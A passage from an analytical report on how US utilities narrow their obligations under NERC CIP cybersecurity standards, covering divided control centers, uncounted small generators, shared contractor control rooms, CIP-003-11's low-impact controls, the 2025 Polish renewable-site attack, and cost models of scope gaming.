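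The glossary is also less decisive than staff suggested. It allows several facilities to count as one control center but does not specify when they must. To fill this gap, staff recommended treating a control center housed within one physical boundary as a single control center. Auditors can check that boundary easily, but it does not always match what an intruder could reach.

| How the utility arranges its 1,600 MW | Most that an intruder could disrupt from one point | Result of the physical test |
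|---|---|---|
| One building, separate operator accounts, same servers | 1,600 MW | One control center, medium |
| One building, separate servers, and a shared standby server that can run everything | 1,600 MW | One control center, medium |
| One building, with separate staff, servers and networks | 900 MW | One control center, medium |
| Two buildings, same servers | 1,600 MW | Unclear, though the definition includes associated data centers |

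A utility with the third arrangement could fairly complain that it gets no credit for doing what a plant owner does in a proper unit split. The National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance that staff quoted recognizes degrees of physical separation, from separate racks in one room to separate sites. One argument for the staff's test is that physical separation is harder to undo than a firewall rule, which a technician can change the day after the audit. Another is that operators in one building may share doors, power supplies and colleagues who fill in on both sides.

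The fourth arrangement is more worrying for security. A utility that relied on the physical test alone could move half its operators across the street, leave the servers where they are and claim two low-impact control centers. Staff partly addressed this by advising that infrastructure shared across a divided control center, such as a backup system, should have the controls that the undivided center would need.

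Staff wrote that the utilities had divided their control centers to "reduce the compliance risk" of the medium-impact controls, and that they "were not fully aware" of the limits on segmentation. The utilities wanted fewer requirements to violate, and they seem to have believed that the standard let them divide a control center as they could divide a plant. Staff found the split in the utilities' procedures for identifying and rating their assets. Auditors always read these procedures, so a utility that expected them to object would be unlikely to describe the split there.

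The utilities therefore meant to reduce their scope, but nothing in the summary suggests that they knowingly broke the rule. Scope gaming, as defined here, does not require a knowing violation. The split was scope gaming if an intruder could reach all the generation through the shared infrastructure, because the utilities made the split to escape requirements and it left the possible harm as large as before.

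Declaring more control centers can also create obligations. CIP-012 requires utilities to protect real-time data that passes between control centers. To be consistent, a utility that declares two control centers in one room should ask whether CIP-012 now covers the data passing between them.

In the same audits, staff found a simpler mistake about such links. Some utilities had left the connection between their main and backup control centers out of their CIP-012 plans. The main site had an active server, while the backup site had a standby server that received periodic copies of the data. Because the standby server was not processing anything, the utilities assumed that the link carried no real-time data. After talking to the utilities and reviewing their evidence, staff concluded that the copies were just as critical as the originals and told utilities to include the links between their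 own control centers. In some cases the utilities had already protected the link well enough, and only their plans were wrong.

### Small generators left out of the total

FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that some companies had mistakenly left distributed energy resources out of the total for criterion 2.11. These resources, such as small solar plants and batteries, are connected to local distribution lines or behind a customer's meter.

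Most of these generators are far too small to belong to the BES, and many that staff saw were below 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA). Staff said they still count under criterion 2.11, which refers to generation without specifying that it must be BES generation. A utility might reasonably assume otherwise, because the standards were written for the BES.

Staff had come across companies operating more than 500 of these resources, with a combined capability of over 1,700 MVA in a single interconnection. The resources average about 3.4 MVA each, so a company that counted only BES generation could have entered zero for all of them. Staff did not say how these companies had rated their control centers.

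The criterion uses megawatts, but staff gave the total as 1,700 megavolt-amperes (MVA). Megavolt-amperes also include power that flows back and forth without doing any work, so a generator's figure in megawatts is usually a little lower. The total reaches 1,500 MW only if the power factor, which is megawatts divided by megavolt-amperes, is at least 0.88. Staff may have used the wrong unit, because they described the total as "net Real Power capability", which is measured in megawatts.

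Their reading of the criterion makes sense given what an attacker could do. If an intruder in the control room switches off 500 small generators, the homes and businesses they supplied will draw the missing power from the transmission grid. Grid operators then have to replace that power immediately, as they would if a large power station failed, and the loss could exceed the reserves on which NERC based the 1,500 MW threshold.

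However, the FERC auditors' reading relies on an omission in the criterion, and it does not cover some control rooms that may be just as dangerous. The auditors applied it to control centers that run both BES and other generation. By the glossary's definition, control center staff monitor and control the BES, so a room that runs only small distributed generators may not count as a control center.

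| BES generation run from the room | Other generation run from the room | Rating if only BES generation counts | Rating on the staff's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 MW | 0 MW | Medium | Medium |
| 1,200 MW | 400 MW | Low | Medium |
| 100 MW at two sites | 1,500 MW | Low | Medium |
| 0 MW | 1,600 MW | Probably not a control center | Probably not a control center |

If a company in the third row sold its two BES sites, the standards might no longer apply to it at all, even though an intruder in its control room could still disrupt 1,500 MW. Auditors could not fix this by applying criterion 2.11 more strictly, because the gap is in the definition.

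Staff also found some companies using the same control center and personnel for distributed and BES generation. Staff cited the 2024 finding. Under that finding, a company can't solve the problem by calling the desk for small generators a separate control center.

FERC (2017) published its first set of lessons, based on several audits, on October 6, 2017. One lesson was to consider all the generation a utility owns, whether or not it belongs to the BES. That lesson had been public for eight years when the 2025 summary cited it, so the findings should not have surprised the industry. But the staff report was not binding, and the criterion's wording has not changed since before the lesson appeared. A utility that read only the standard would find no mention of small generators.

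In one useful change, staff wrote in 2025 of generation operated from the same control center, rather than generation that a utility owns, as they had in 2017. If a utility owns 1,300 MW and runs another 300 MW for a neighbor, the total would be 1,300 MW under a literal reading of the 2017 lesson, although an intruder in the control room could disrupt 1,600 MW.

Staff wrote that the companies "failed to consider" the small generators and did not suggest a motive. The companies may have simply overlooked them, or sincerely believed that only BES generation counts. A company that had read the 2017 lesson and still left them out would be harder to excuse, but the summary does not show whether any had. An auditor could look for evidence in emails or earlier drafts of the calculation.

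The remedy was to document all generation run from a control center, including small generators, and to rate the control center medium if the total passes 1,500 MW. Companies will also need to watch the total between reviews, because a fleet that grows by 3 MW at a time can pass the threshold without anyone noticing, and the next mandatory review may be more than a year away. A utility could recalculate the total whenever it adds a generator, or start preparing for a medium rating at, say, 1,400 MW.

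### One control room for several companies

If several companies use the same control room, counting only what one of them operates can make its rating too low. FERC staff reported this problem on October 13, 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber, the staff found affiliates and outside firms that monitored and controlled the generation of several registered generator operators from one place. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems low.

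The consultant Keirsten Brager describes two arrangements in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. In one, a parent company not registered with NERC ran the generation. In the other, the operators shared a contractor. None of the operators' procedures for rating their systems accounted for the combined total.

Suppose a contractor runs the plants of three unrelated companies from a single room.

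| Company | Generation | Rating it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 600 MW | Low |
| Operator B | 550 MW | Low |
| Operator C | 500 MW | Low |
| The contractor, which is not on NERC's register | Runs all 1,650 MW | None |

An auditor who visits Operator A and checks its figures will find that its plants do add up to 600 MW. Only someone who visits the contractor's control room, or asks who else uses it, could discover the problem. This makes the problem harder to detect than the 2025 omission, where one company had all the information.

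The wording leaves room for disagreement. As staff described it in 2025, criterion 2.11 applies to a control center "used to perform" a generator operator's functions. The contractor's room fits that description, and it controls 1,650 MW. But the glossary uses the singular, referring to "a Generator Operator" with generation at two or more locations. An operator that read this literally would count only its own plants. If Operator C had one plant, it might conclude that it had no control center. The staff's approach considers what an intruder could reach through the contractor's servers, which is all three companies' plants, regardless of their contracts.

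Neither of Ampyx Cyber's articles reports a motive. Companies hire contractors to save money on round-the-clock staffing, and a parent may hold its plants in separate subsidiaries for financial or tax reasons. A parent that wanted to avoid a medium rating could also use this structure, dividing 1,650 MW among three subsidiaries while keeping one control room. The security problem is the same in either case, but an auditor who wanted to tell them apart would need to know when and why the parent created the subsidiaries.

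Staff advised identifying and categorizing all the BES Cyber Systems used to operate generation, including, by Ampyx Cyber's account, those that belong to an affiliate or vendor. An operator may not have the information to do this. Operator A may not know who the contractor's other customers are, and the contractor may have promised them confidentiality. If the contractor runs 1,100 MW for A and C and then takes on Operator B, the control center passes 1,500 MW, and A's rating should rise even though nothing at A has changed.

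Operators could solve part of this by contract. The contractor would tell each customer how many megawatts it runs in each interconnection, without naming the other customers, and would warn them before the total passed the threshold. Each operator would still have to make sure that someone applied the medium-impact requirements in a room it does not own, and three operators might each give the contractor different instructions. In 2017, FERC staff advised owners who share a facility to coordinate their ratings and document who is responsible for what. The 2025 summary added that companies should perform due diligence when they rely on outsiders for compliance work. NERC could also consider registering the contractor, which would put the duty on the company that runs the plants and knows the total.

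NERC has made shared control a priority in its annual plan, which lists the risks that the regional bodies should concentrate on. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that "Aggregation of Control" moves from a heading on the changing grid to one on security. The 2027 plan also lists Requirement R2 of CIP-002, on reviewing and approving the ratings, where the 2026 plan listed only R1. Adding R2 is sensible because a rating can become wrong between reviews when a contractor gains a customer. The regional bodies do not have to examine every listed risk at every company, so an audit may still not check who else uses an operator's control room.

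### Power plants that ran before anyone had rated them

The 2026 audits also found new plants whose owners had not yet identified or categorized the plants' BES Cyber Systems. According to Ampyx Cyber, these were inverter-based resources, which connect to the grid through power electronics and include most solar, wind and battery plants. In multiple cases, the plant had already finished initial testing, was in commercial operation and exceeded the size threshold for the BES.

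Some of the owners were not on NERC's register, so they had never applied CIP-002. Others were registered and already had to follow the CIP standards, but had not assessed their new plants. Staff said both problems arose because owners misunderstood or did not know NERC's definition of the commercial operation date. NERC defines this as the date after which testing and commissioning are complete and the plant can start producing electricity for sale.

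The definition is harder to apply to a plant that opens in stages. Solar, wind and battery plants generally enter the BES when they total more than 75 MVA at a common connection of 100 kV or above. A 200 MVA solar farm that opens in four 50 MVA phases at one such connection passes that threshold when its second phase begins commercial operation. NERC expects the owner's registration to take effect on that date.

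Several owners told the auditors that they had planned to wait until the last phase of their plant was complete before looking at registration and CIP-002. Electricity markets had let them connect in phases, so their plants had more than one commercial operation date. One company operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering. The owner of the solar farm would make the same mistake if it ran two or three phases without registering while it finished the fourth.

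These owners chose their timing, but they explained it to federal auditors, which suggests they thought it was correct. The misunderstanding is believable because one plant can have several commercial operation dates. Companies that were already registered have a weaker excuse, since they had staff who knew the CIP standards and could have asked NERC which date counted.

Delaying registration also saves money, whatever the reason for the delay. NERC expects every generating resource to be "100% compliant" with the applicable standards on the day registration takes effect. A similar rule under version 1 of CIP-002 discouraged utilities from listing more critical assets. The owner of a new solar farm can comply more easily because it knows months ahead when each phase will open and can prepare during construction, but it still avoids those obligations for as long as it delays registration.

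A solar farm of this size would usually rate low, so the missing protections would be the basic ones in CIP-003. The delay can matter more at the control center that runs the farm. If that control center already runs 1,480 MW, the farm's first phase would take the center's total past 1,500 MW under the staff's 2025 reading, even though the farm itself would still be too small for the BES. An owner who put off all CIP-002 work until the fourth phase would miss both changes.

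Brager reads the 2026 findings as cases in which a company's capability had grown beyond what its latest review covered. For plants built in phases, the remedy is to do the review when a phase crosses the threshold instead of when construction ends. That depends on the owner knowing the rule. FERC's audits are slow to find owners who don't, because staff choose companies to audit from NERC's register, so they won't choose an owner that hasn't registered. A regional body could find unregistered owners sooner by comparing the register with grid operators' lists of newly connected plants.

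## Stronger requirements for low-impact systems

Regulators can limit the damage from scope reduction, whatever its motive, by raising the minimum requirements for every system. A control center rated too low would then be better protected. NERC and FERC have raised the minimum several times since version 5. Their latest change, CIP-003-11, takes effect in 2029. They adopted it because an attacker could disrupt many small sites at once, not to address scope reduction.

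### From written policies to controls on vendors

Under version 5, the owner of a low-impact system needed little more than written policies on security awareness, physical security, electronic access and incident response. CIP-003-6, which FERC approved in January 2016, required plans and some controls, such as allowing only necessary network traffic into a site. The next version required owners to check laptops and USB drives for malicious software before connecting them.

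These requirements apply to whole sites because there are so many devices. According to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), version 5 expanded the standards' coverage from a fairly small number of critical devices to millions.

CIP-003-9 added controls on vendor connections. A turbine manufacturer, for example, may connect to its customers' plants to diagnose faults, so an intruder at the manufacturer could reach all of those plants. Since April 1, 2026, owners have had to be able to tell when a vendor is connected, cut the connection, and detect malicious traffic on it. FERC approved the standard on March 16, 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). NERC's board had endorsed the controls in February 2020, so they took more than six years to take effect.

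### How small plants add up to a large loss

CIP-002's thresholds apply to one plant, substation or control center at a time. An attacker who compromises several low-impact sites can therefore cause a combined loss above the threshold without compromising any medium-impact system. In these invented examples, all the plants are in one interconnection and no other criterion applies to them.

| What the attacker shuts down | Total loss | Rating of the systems |
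|---|---|---|
| One 1,600 MW plant, through a shared control system | 1,600 MW | Medium |
| Four 400 MW gas plants with different owners | 1,600 MW | Low |
| Sixteen 100 MW wind farms, run in pairs from eight owners' control centers | 1,600 MW | Low |

Each loss exceeds the reserves NERC used to derive its 1,500 MW threshold. The last attack would usually require more than 16 wind farms, because they rarely all run at full output. At 40 percent output, the attacker would need 40.

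Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A 400 MW threshold would cover the gas plants but miss the wind farms, and one low enough to cover the wind farms would move a great many plants into the medium category. NERC's staff found that the vast majority of low-impact generating sites were below 500 MW.

Assante warned in 2009 about simultaneous misuse of equipment, but regulators took up the question for small sites much later. In June 2020, FERC asked in *Potential Enhancements to the Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* whether the standards adequately addressed a coordinated attack on dispersed targets. The American Public Power Association later recounted that it and the Large Public Power Council had replied that low-impact systems needed no additional standards.

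That December, investigators disclosed that attackers had compromised SolarWinds Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. NERC's board responded in February 2021 by withdrawing CIP-002-6, which would have let more transmission control centers be rated low-impact. It also ordered a review of the risk from low-impact sites.

The review team considered eight ways of attacking many low-impact systems at once. It ranked unauthorized remote access and malicious software highest, based on ease, probability and effect on operations. It then compared these methods with the existing rules and gave two gaps high priority. Owners did not have to make remote users log in before reaching a low-impact network, and they had to look for malicious traffic only on vendors' connections.

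The team nevertheless advised NERC to keep the rating criteria unchanged. It reasoned that each of these systems is low impact by itself, because operators design the grid to survive the loss of any single plant or line. Ten of the team's 15 members came from industry associations, whose members save money when more systems rate low. Still, the team's conclusion is reasonable, since a threshold for single facilities can't measure how many facilities one attacker can reach.

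### What CIP-003-11 adds

FERC approved CIP-003-11 on March 19, 2026, and its order took effect on May 26. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) gives owners until the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 36 months after that date, which is July 1, 2029. The drafters allowed this long partly because some owners had just paid for equipment to monitor vendors and would now have to monitor everyone.

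| Control at a low-impact site | CIP-003-9, in force now | CIP-003-11, from July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only necessary traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Identify and cut off vendors' connections | Yes | Yes |
| Detect malicious traffic | On vendors' connections | On all covered connections, in both directions |
| Make users log in | On dial-up connections | On all covered connections, before users reach the network |
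| Protect passwords on their way to the site or login system | No | Yes |

At present a firewall may admit anyone whose messages seem to come from an approved address, which an attacker can fake. The login requirement is meant to prevent this and to keep an intruder at one site from moving freely to others. Folkerth explains that the login must happen on a separate network, so that a user who fails it never reaches the low-impact systems. The password rule makes it harder for someone intercepting traffic to steal a working login.

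Detection is meant to catch intruders who get past the other controls. An owner might install software that compares network traffic with known attacks. The owner does not need to install it at every substation, because NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2024) allows one detector at a central hub that the sites' traffic passes through.

In *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC justified these controls by saying they should make it harder to attack many low-impact systems together or to use one of them as a route into a medium- or high-impact system.

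The controls on network connections apply only where a routable protocol crosses the site's boundary. They no longer apply if the owner replaces the routable connection with a serial line, a change utilities could also use to avoid requirements under the first CIP standards. Time-sensitive communications between protective relays are also exempt.

The standard does not define "user", and Folkerth thinks the word could cover a person, an operations center or an AI agent. In NERC's *Comment Report* (2024), CenterPoint Energy asked the drafters to limit the term to a "person", because many automated systems use their own accounts to manage several sites. CenterPoint said some of these systems were already separated from the internet and office networks. But a coordinated attacker would want an account that can reach many sites, so the drafters had good reason to keep the broader word.

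### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, describes how they did it.

Every farm had a firewall that also accepted remote connections from the internet. Users could log in with only a password, without a second check such as a code from a phone. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers first got in, because the attackers had reset the firewalls and erased the records. Some of the firewalls had contained known flaws. Companies in the industry also often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given the attackers access to many farms.

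Once inside, the attackers used default passwords to reach the remote terminal units, which link a farm to the grid operator. They loaded corrupted software onto some of these units and tried to delete all the files on others. They also reset the converters between network and serial links. At least part of the attack seems to have been automated.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers' access created a risk of interrupted generation. It also reported that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. The attack is good evidence that one group can break into dozens of small sites and damage them on the same day, but it doesn't show that such a group could cause a blackout.

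The attackers did shut down a steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Operators responded quickly, and the heating stayed on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, which someone had misconfigured so that any connected device could communicate with any other.

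CIP-003-11 might not have prevented the attack on the farms. Their firewalls already required a login, and the standard does not require a second login check, different passwords at each site or changes to default passwords. It would have had a better chance of helping to detect the attackers, who had changed computer settings at some farms on December 8 and had scanned the network and tried passwords at others on December 25. But some of this activity took place inside the farms, where CIP-003-11 requires no monitoring. A detector at a central hub would also miss traffic that passes directly between two sites, which the misconfigured mobile network allowed.

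In 2022, NERC's review team listed the lack of a second login check as a gap but did not recommend requiring one. *CIP Roadmap*, a NERC presentation (Buchanan, 2026), reports that NERC started a project in May 2026 to require such a check for remote access to low-impact systems.

### What the higher minimum costs

FERC estimated that the added paperwork would take each of the 1,673 US companies that must follow the CIP standards 154 hours over three years. This would cost $14,938 per company and about $25 million in total. For the 406 companies it counted as small, FERC added about $19,000 each to put the controls in place, bringing the cost to $33,938 per company. It did not consider this a significant economic impact.

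These figures probably understate the cost for some owners. FERC did not explain the $19,000 figure or give a matching one for the other 1,267 companies, which include those with the most sites. FirstEnergy, which owns several utilities, disputed that the detection rule was cost-effective and said the drafters had made flawed assumptions about utilities' network layouts. A utility whose traffic does not pass through a hub may need many detectors instead of one.

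Utilities are also constrained by staffing and time. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in California, said it would need more staff in a region with little cybersecurity training. Folkerth warns that even three years may be tight for medium and large companies, partly because equipment can take a long time to arrive.

Most of the industry accepted the cost of the controls. In late 2024, all but five respondents to NERC's question about the controls supported the wording. A year later, six associations expressed support in *Comments of the Trade Associations* (2025). They included the two public power groups that had called further standards unnecessary in 2020.

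Two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the standard required too little. Haddad objected that owners would have to detect intruders but not respond to them, and he wanted shared security centers and help for small utilities. Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and mandatory network segmentation. FERC declined to add these, noting that owners must already have an incident response plan. Folkerth thinks that detecting an attack implies a duty to use the plan, though the standard does not state this duty.

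### Whether small sites deserve the attention

A company that spends more time on small sites may have less for large ones. NERC's review team made this argument against protecting each low-impact device individually, quoting the saying that "a focus on everything is a focus on nothing". The argument is strong against requiring patches for millions of devices, but weaker against requiring a login at the edge of a site, because that login protects every device behind it from outsiders without a valid account.

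Companies that answered a recent NERC survey also ranked other risks above "Insufficient Low-Impact Security." It came twelfth of 21, based on 88 responses, according to Buchanan's presentation. Supply chain attacks and malicious software came first and second. Attackers could use either against hundreds of low-impact sites, so the ranking does not show that those sites are safe.

The other main doubt is whether anyone could carry out a large enough attack. Alrich thought it would be very hard. Events in Poland partly support him, because the attackers reached dozens of farms without threatening the grid as a whole. To cause a blackout, an attacker would have to choose sites whose combined loss mattered and shut them down at about the same time. Few planners have studied which combinations of sites would matter. In 2023, according to Utility Dive, NERC acknowledged that standard industry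 practice did not generally include studies of coordinated cyberattacks.

The case for CIP-003-11 therefore rests on attackers' demonstrated ability to enter many sites and an uncertain estimate of the harm. This justifies inexpensive controls at the edge of each site, but it would be weak support for applying all the medium-impact requirements at every site.

### Whether owners will still want a low rating

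CIP-003-11 only slightly reduces what a utility saves from a low rating. Adamski estimated that extending a medium-impact program to a whole plant would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. FERC estimates that complying with CIP-003-11 would cost a small company $33,938, as a one-time expense. These estimates are for different kinds of company, but even if the new cost were five times FERC's estimate, it would be about $170,000, probably less than one year's saving.

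The remaining difference is that CIP-003-11 does not require work such as checking for patches and recording approved configurations. It also explicitly exempts owners from keeping a list of authorized users, so an auditor can confirm that a site requires a login but may find no record of who is supposed to have one.

Bonneville Power Administration and Entergy objected that low-impact substations would have to detect malicious traffic when medium-impact substations did not, because the standards required detection for medium-impact systems only at control centers. Bonneville suggested dropping or narrowing the low-impact rule. FERC has since narrowed the gap between the two sets of requirements by approving CIP-015-1. Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems* explains that this standard requires monitoring inside the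 networks of medium-impact systems that have External Routable Connectivity.

The higher minimum does more to limit the harm from a wrong rating than to discourage one. Suppose a company wrongly divides its 1,600 MW control center into two low-impact ones. From July 2029, it will still have to watch for malicious traffic and make remote users log in, even if no auditor notices the split. But an intruder may still find a flaw that the company never patched.

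Some transmission control centers will lose protection before the new minimum requirements begin. CIP-002-8 lets them drop from medium to low impact in July 2028, a year before CIP-003-11 takes effect. NERC's board withdrew an earlier version of that change in 2021 because it wanted more caution about letting companies rate systems as low impact.

Raising the minimum requirements also increases the incentive to avoid the standards entirely. The solar owners who had not registered by FERC's 2026 audits would have saved more by delaying registration if CIP-003-11 had been in force. Regulators who strengthen the lowest category therefore need to check more carefully who remains outside the standards.

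NERC may go further than CIP-003-11. Buchanan lists a planned evaluation of basic security across all grid systems, especially low-impact ones, including whether owners know what devices they have and keep them patched. Requirements on those subjects would cut the saving from a low rating much more than CIP-003-11 does. They would also weaken a useful incentive to segment control systems. NERC's review team found that the 1,500 MW criterion had led many plant owners to do this, but owners would have less reason to pay for it if both ratings required nearly the same work.

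## What the grid cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten ways companies have reduced what the CIP standards require of them. It includes mistakes because a wrongly low rating leaves the same security gap whatever caused it.

| Case | What the rule measures | Who controls that quantity | What the company changed | Did an attacker's reach shrink? | How the case came to light |
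|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists of critical assets, versions 1 to 3 | The utility's own judgment | The utility | Its method and its list | No | NERC's 2008 survey and later count of assets |
| Disconnected substations | Routable links to the outside | The utility | Cables and network equipment | Yes, unless a serial line carries the same commands | Consultants' reports |
| A large power plant split into separate units | Megawatts that one shared system can affect | The owner | Networks, wiring and programs | Yes, if the separation is real | Owners claim the low rating openly |
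| Blackstart units withdrawn from service | A place in the restoration plan | The owner and the transmission operator | The service it offers | Yes, but the grid lost the unit too | A reliability coordinator's report to NERC |
| Medium rating limited to a plant's voltage equipment | A coordinator's designation | Mainly the coordinator | How much of the plant it protects at medium impact | Yes, if nobody can reach that equipment from the rest of the plant | Emails to owners and a request to NERC |
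| Transmission owners with no "control center" | Authority to operate the lines | The owner and the operator, by agreement | The agreement, or how it reads the definition | No | NERC's work on a new definition |
| One control center declared as several | Megawatts per control center | The utility | Operator accounts and its list | No, if the parts share servers | Federal audits, 2024 |
| Small generators left out of the total | Megawatts per control center | The company | Only the sum | No | Federal audits, 2025 |
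| One control room for several operators | Megawatts per control center | The operators and their parent or contractor | Who runs the plants | No, and it may have grown | Federal audits, 2026 |
| New plants without a rating | Capacity in commercial operation | The owner | When it registers | No | Federal audits, 2026 |

In nearly every case, the company controls the quantity that determines its obligations, and it usually measures that quantity too. An attacker's reach shrank only where the company changed equipment or gave up a service, and changing equipment was not always enough. The utilities that divided their control centers installed electronic access controls, but an intruder who took over shared servers could bypass them.

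On the published record, only the divided control centers come close to meeting both parts of the definition of scope gaming. FERC staff reported that the utilities wanted fewer requirements, and the centers' shared infrastructure suggests the possible harm stayed the same. In the other cases where the possible harm did not shrink, the motive is unknown or in dispute.

### Four mechanisms

The simplest way to reduce scope is to leave an asset off the list. Utilities did this under the first CIP standards, and the companies that left out small generators or had not registered new plants did much the same. This cannot make the asset more secure. At best it does no harm, because the asset is unimportant and the company can spend the money saved on more important equipment.

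A company can also change the property that the rule measures, but this improves security only if an attacker needs that property. Removing the path to a relay helps because an intruder needs it, while an agreement that gives another company the legal authority to open a circuit breaker doesn't help, because an intruder can open the breaker without that authority. Withdrawing blackstart capability reduces what an intruder can disrupt, but the grid also loses the capability that the rule was meant to protect.

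Dividing the unit that the rule measures improves security if the division stops an intruder who is already on one side of it. Separate networks, wiring and programs can do this at a power plant, but separate operator accounts on the same servers cannot do it at a control center. The wording of the rule also affects how easily a company can make a false division. Criterion 2.1 depends on what a system can affect, which doesn't change if the owner gives the system three names. Criterion 2.11 depends on what a control center runs, so a company can lower the total for each one by declaring more control centers.

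Moving control to another legal entity improves security if the computers and staff move too, as in a sale to a company with its own control center. It can also weaken security. If the three hypothetical operators that share a contractor had each closed its own control room to use the contractor's, an intruder in one room could have disrupted up to 1,650 MW instead of 600 MW, even though no operator's own total would have changed.

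Companies can also try to narrow the rule itself. One person who had helped draft CIP standards told Sahin and colleagues that some people from small utilities volunteer as drafters only to keep low-impact systems out of a new standard. The US Transportation Security Administration narrowed its 2021 pipeline rule after pipeline companies objected. Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, explains that the first version covered all of a company's systems, while the revision covers only "critical cyber systems", those whose compromise could disrupt operations. Outsiders can at least read and criticize a rule narrowed by lobbying, whereas a utility's ratings are not public.

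### When reducing scope saves money

An owner gains from reconfiguring its systems when

C < M − L

where C is the yearly cost of the change, M is the yearly cost of meeting the medium-impact requirements, and L is the yearly cost of meeting the low-impact ones. If the change is a one-time expense, the owner can spread it over the years it will last.

At a hypothetical plant, a full split would bring every system down to low impact. Replacing the medium-impact program with the low-impact one would cut annual costs from $900,000 to $200,000, saving $700,000. The split would cost $4 million, or $400,000 a year over ten years, plus $100,000 a year to keep the units separate, so the owner would gain $200,000 a year. If the owner instead relabeled its consoles and redrew its network diagrams for $20,000 a year, it would gain $680,000 a year.

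The next table changes one condition at a time. All figures are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Condition | Saving (M − L) | Gain from a real split | Gain from relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 700 | 200 | 680 |
| Low-impact requirements cost $250,000 more a year | 450 | −50 | 430 |
| Hidden links between the units raise the price of the split to $7 million | 700 | −100 | 680 |
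| Auditors have a 10 percent chance each year of catching a false split, and the penalty is $8 million | 700 | 200 | −120 |

Raising the minimum requirements makes the real split unprofitable long before it makes relabeling unprofitable. In this example, relabeling would save money until the low-impact program cost more than $880,000 a year, and by then complying with either rating would cost nearly the same.

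Making a change require more work has the same drawback if the extra work falls on the engineering. Auditors can better direct that extra work by asking for evidence such as wiring drawings and copies of the controllers' programs. This adds little work for an owner who has done the engineering, since it will already have most of these records, but an owner who only relabeled its consoles would have to forge them.

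The threat of reclassification mainly affects the false split. With a yearly chance p of reclassification, and a cost F for the penalty and for catching up in a hurry, the owner gains only if

C + pF < M − L

An audit poses little risk to a properly separated plant, so p is close to zero. Relabeling loses money only if pF exceeds $680,000. That requires a cost F above $6.8 million if the yearly chance p is 10 percent, or above $34 million if it is 2 percent.

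Of the 22 people Sahin and colleagues interviewed, 17 considered fines essential, but 12 said that penalties did not deter companies enough. One recalled that a fine of about $10 million on Duke, a large utility, had caught the industry's attention. Even a fine of that size would deter the owner in the example only if the yearly chance of discovery were above 6.8 percent.

That chance may be rising for shared control rooms. NERC's 2027 monitoring plan has five risk categories, down from seven, and Ampyx Cyber reports that shared control is still on the list.

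Penalties have less effect on a company that believes it is following the rules, because it sees no risk of reclassification. In the 2024 audits, staff thought the utilities had not fully understood the limits on dividing a control center. A worked example in the standard might have corrected that misunderstanding more easily than a fine.

The inequality also omits the owner's losses from an attack. Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about US cybersecurity policy for critical infrastructure. They concluded that the main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to a firm's operations and the regulatory pressure on the firm. If weaker defenses after the split raised the owner's expected losses from attacks by $200,000 a year, the split in the example would only break even. But an owner has little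 financial reason to count losses that fall on other utilities and their customers, so it will usually undervalue security.

### Studies of firms that stay below a threshold

Economists have studied similar behavior in other industries and call it bunching. They count the firms at each size and estimate how many there would be without the rule's size threshold. An unusually large number of firms just below the threshold suggests that some are avoiding the rule.

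*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* applied this method to US companies whose public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was near $75 million. Some securities rules are stricter above that threshold. The study found no detectable bunching from 1993 to 2002, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules. Bunching was modest but statistically significant over 2003 to 2015 as a whole, though it almost disappeared from 2010 onward. A threshold therefore doesn't always lead to widespread or lasting avoidance, even when firms complain about the rule.

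Researchers also use bunching to estimate what regulation costs, as in the study summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021). But according to the securities study, the amount of bunching does not by itself reveal compliance costs, because nobody can observe what firms spend to keep their float down. Likewise, if an owner splits a power plant to save money, an observer learns that the owner expected C to be less than M − L, but not the size of either amount.

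Avoiding a threshold can also harm the people a rule is meant to help. In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) studied a 1995 reform of the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages US banks to lend in poorer areas. The reform split banks into two evaluation tiers at $250 million in assets, and banks bunched below that line. Compared with other banks, those that had been near the threshold before the reform slowed their asset growth after it, particularly in real estate and business loans. They also rejected more loan applications in low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up the lost lending.

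These banks changed their business as well as their paperwork, and borrowers bore some of the cost. The closest grid case is the withdrawal of blackstart units. The owner actually gives up the characteristic that the rule measures, and the public loses a service it may need.

Repeating these studies on the grid would be difficult. An 1,800 MW plant stays the same size when its owner splits the controls, so a count of plants by size would miss every split. Researchers would need to know how many megawatts each control system or control center could affect before and after version 5 took effect, and nobody publishes those figures. They would also have few plants to study. NERC estimated that only about 146 in the United States met the 1,500 MW criterion, so a handful of plants just below it could be there by chance.

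Scholars of the CIP standards have relied largely on interviews. Neither the CIRI summary of Clark-Ginsberg and Slayton's work nor the study by Sahin and colleagues reports how often utilities changed a rating or whether those changes made the grid safer. One participant in the Sahin study said the cost of the standards would put blackstart generators out of business. That prediction supports the drafters' reason for rating these generators low, but it comes from only one person.

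### Limits of the evidence

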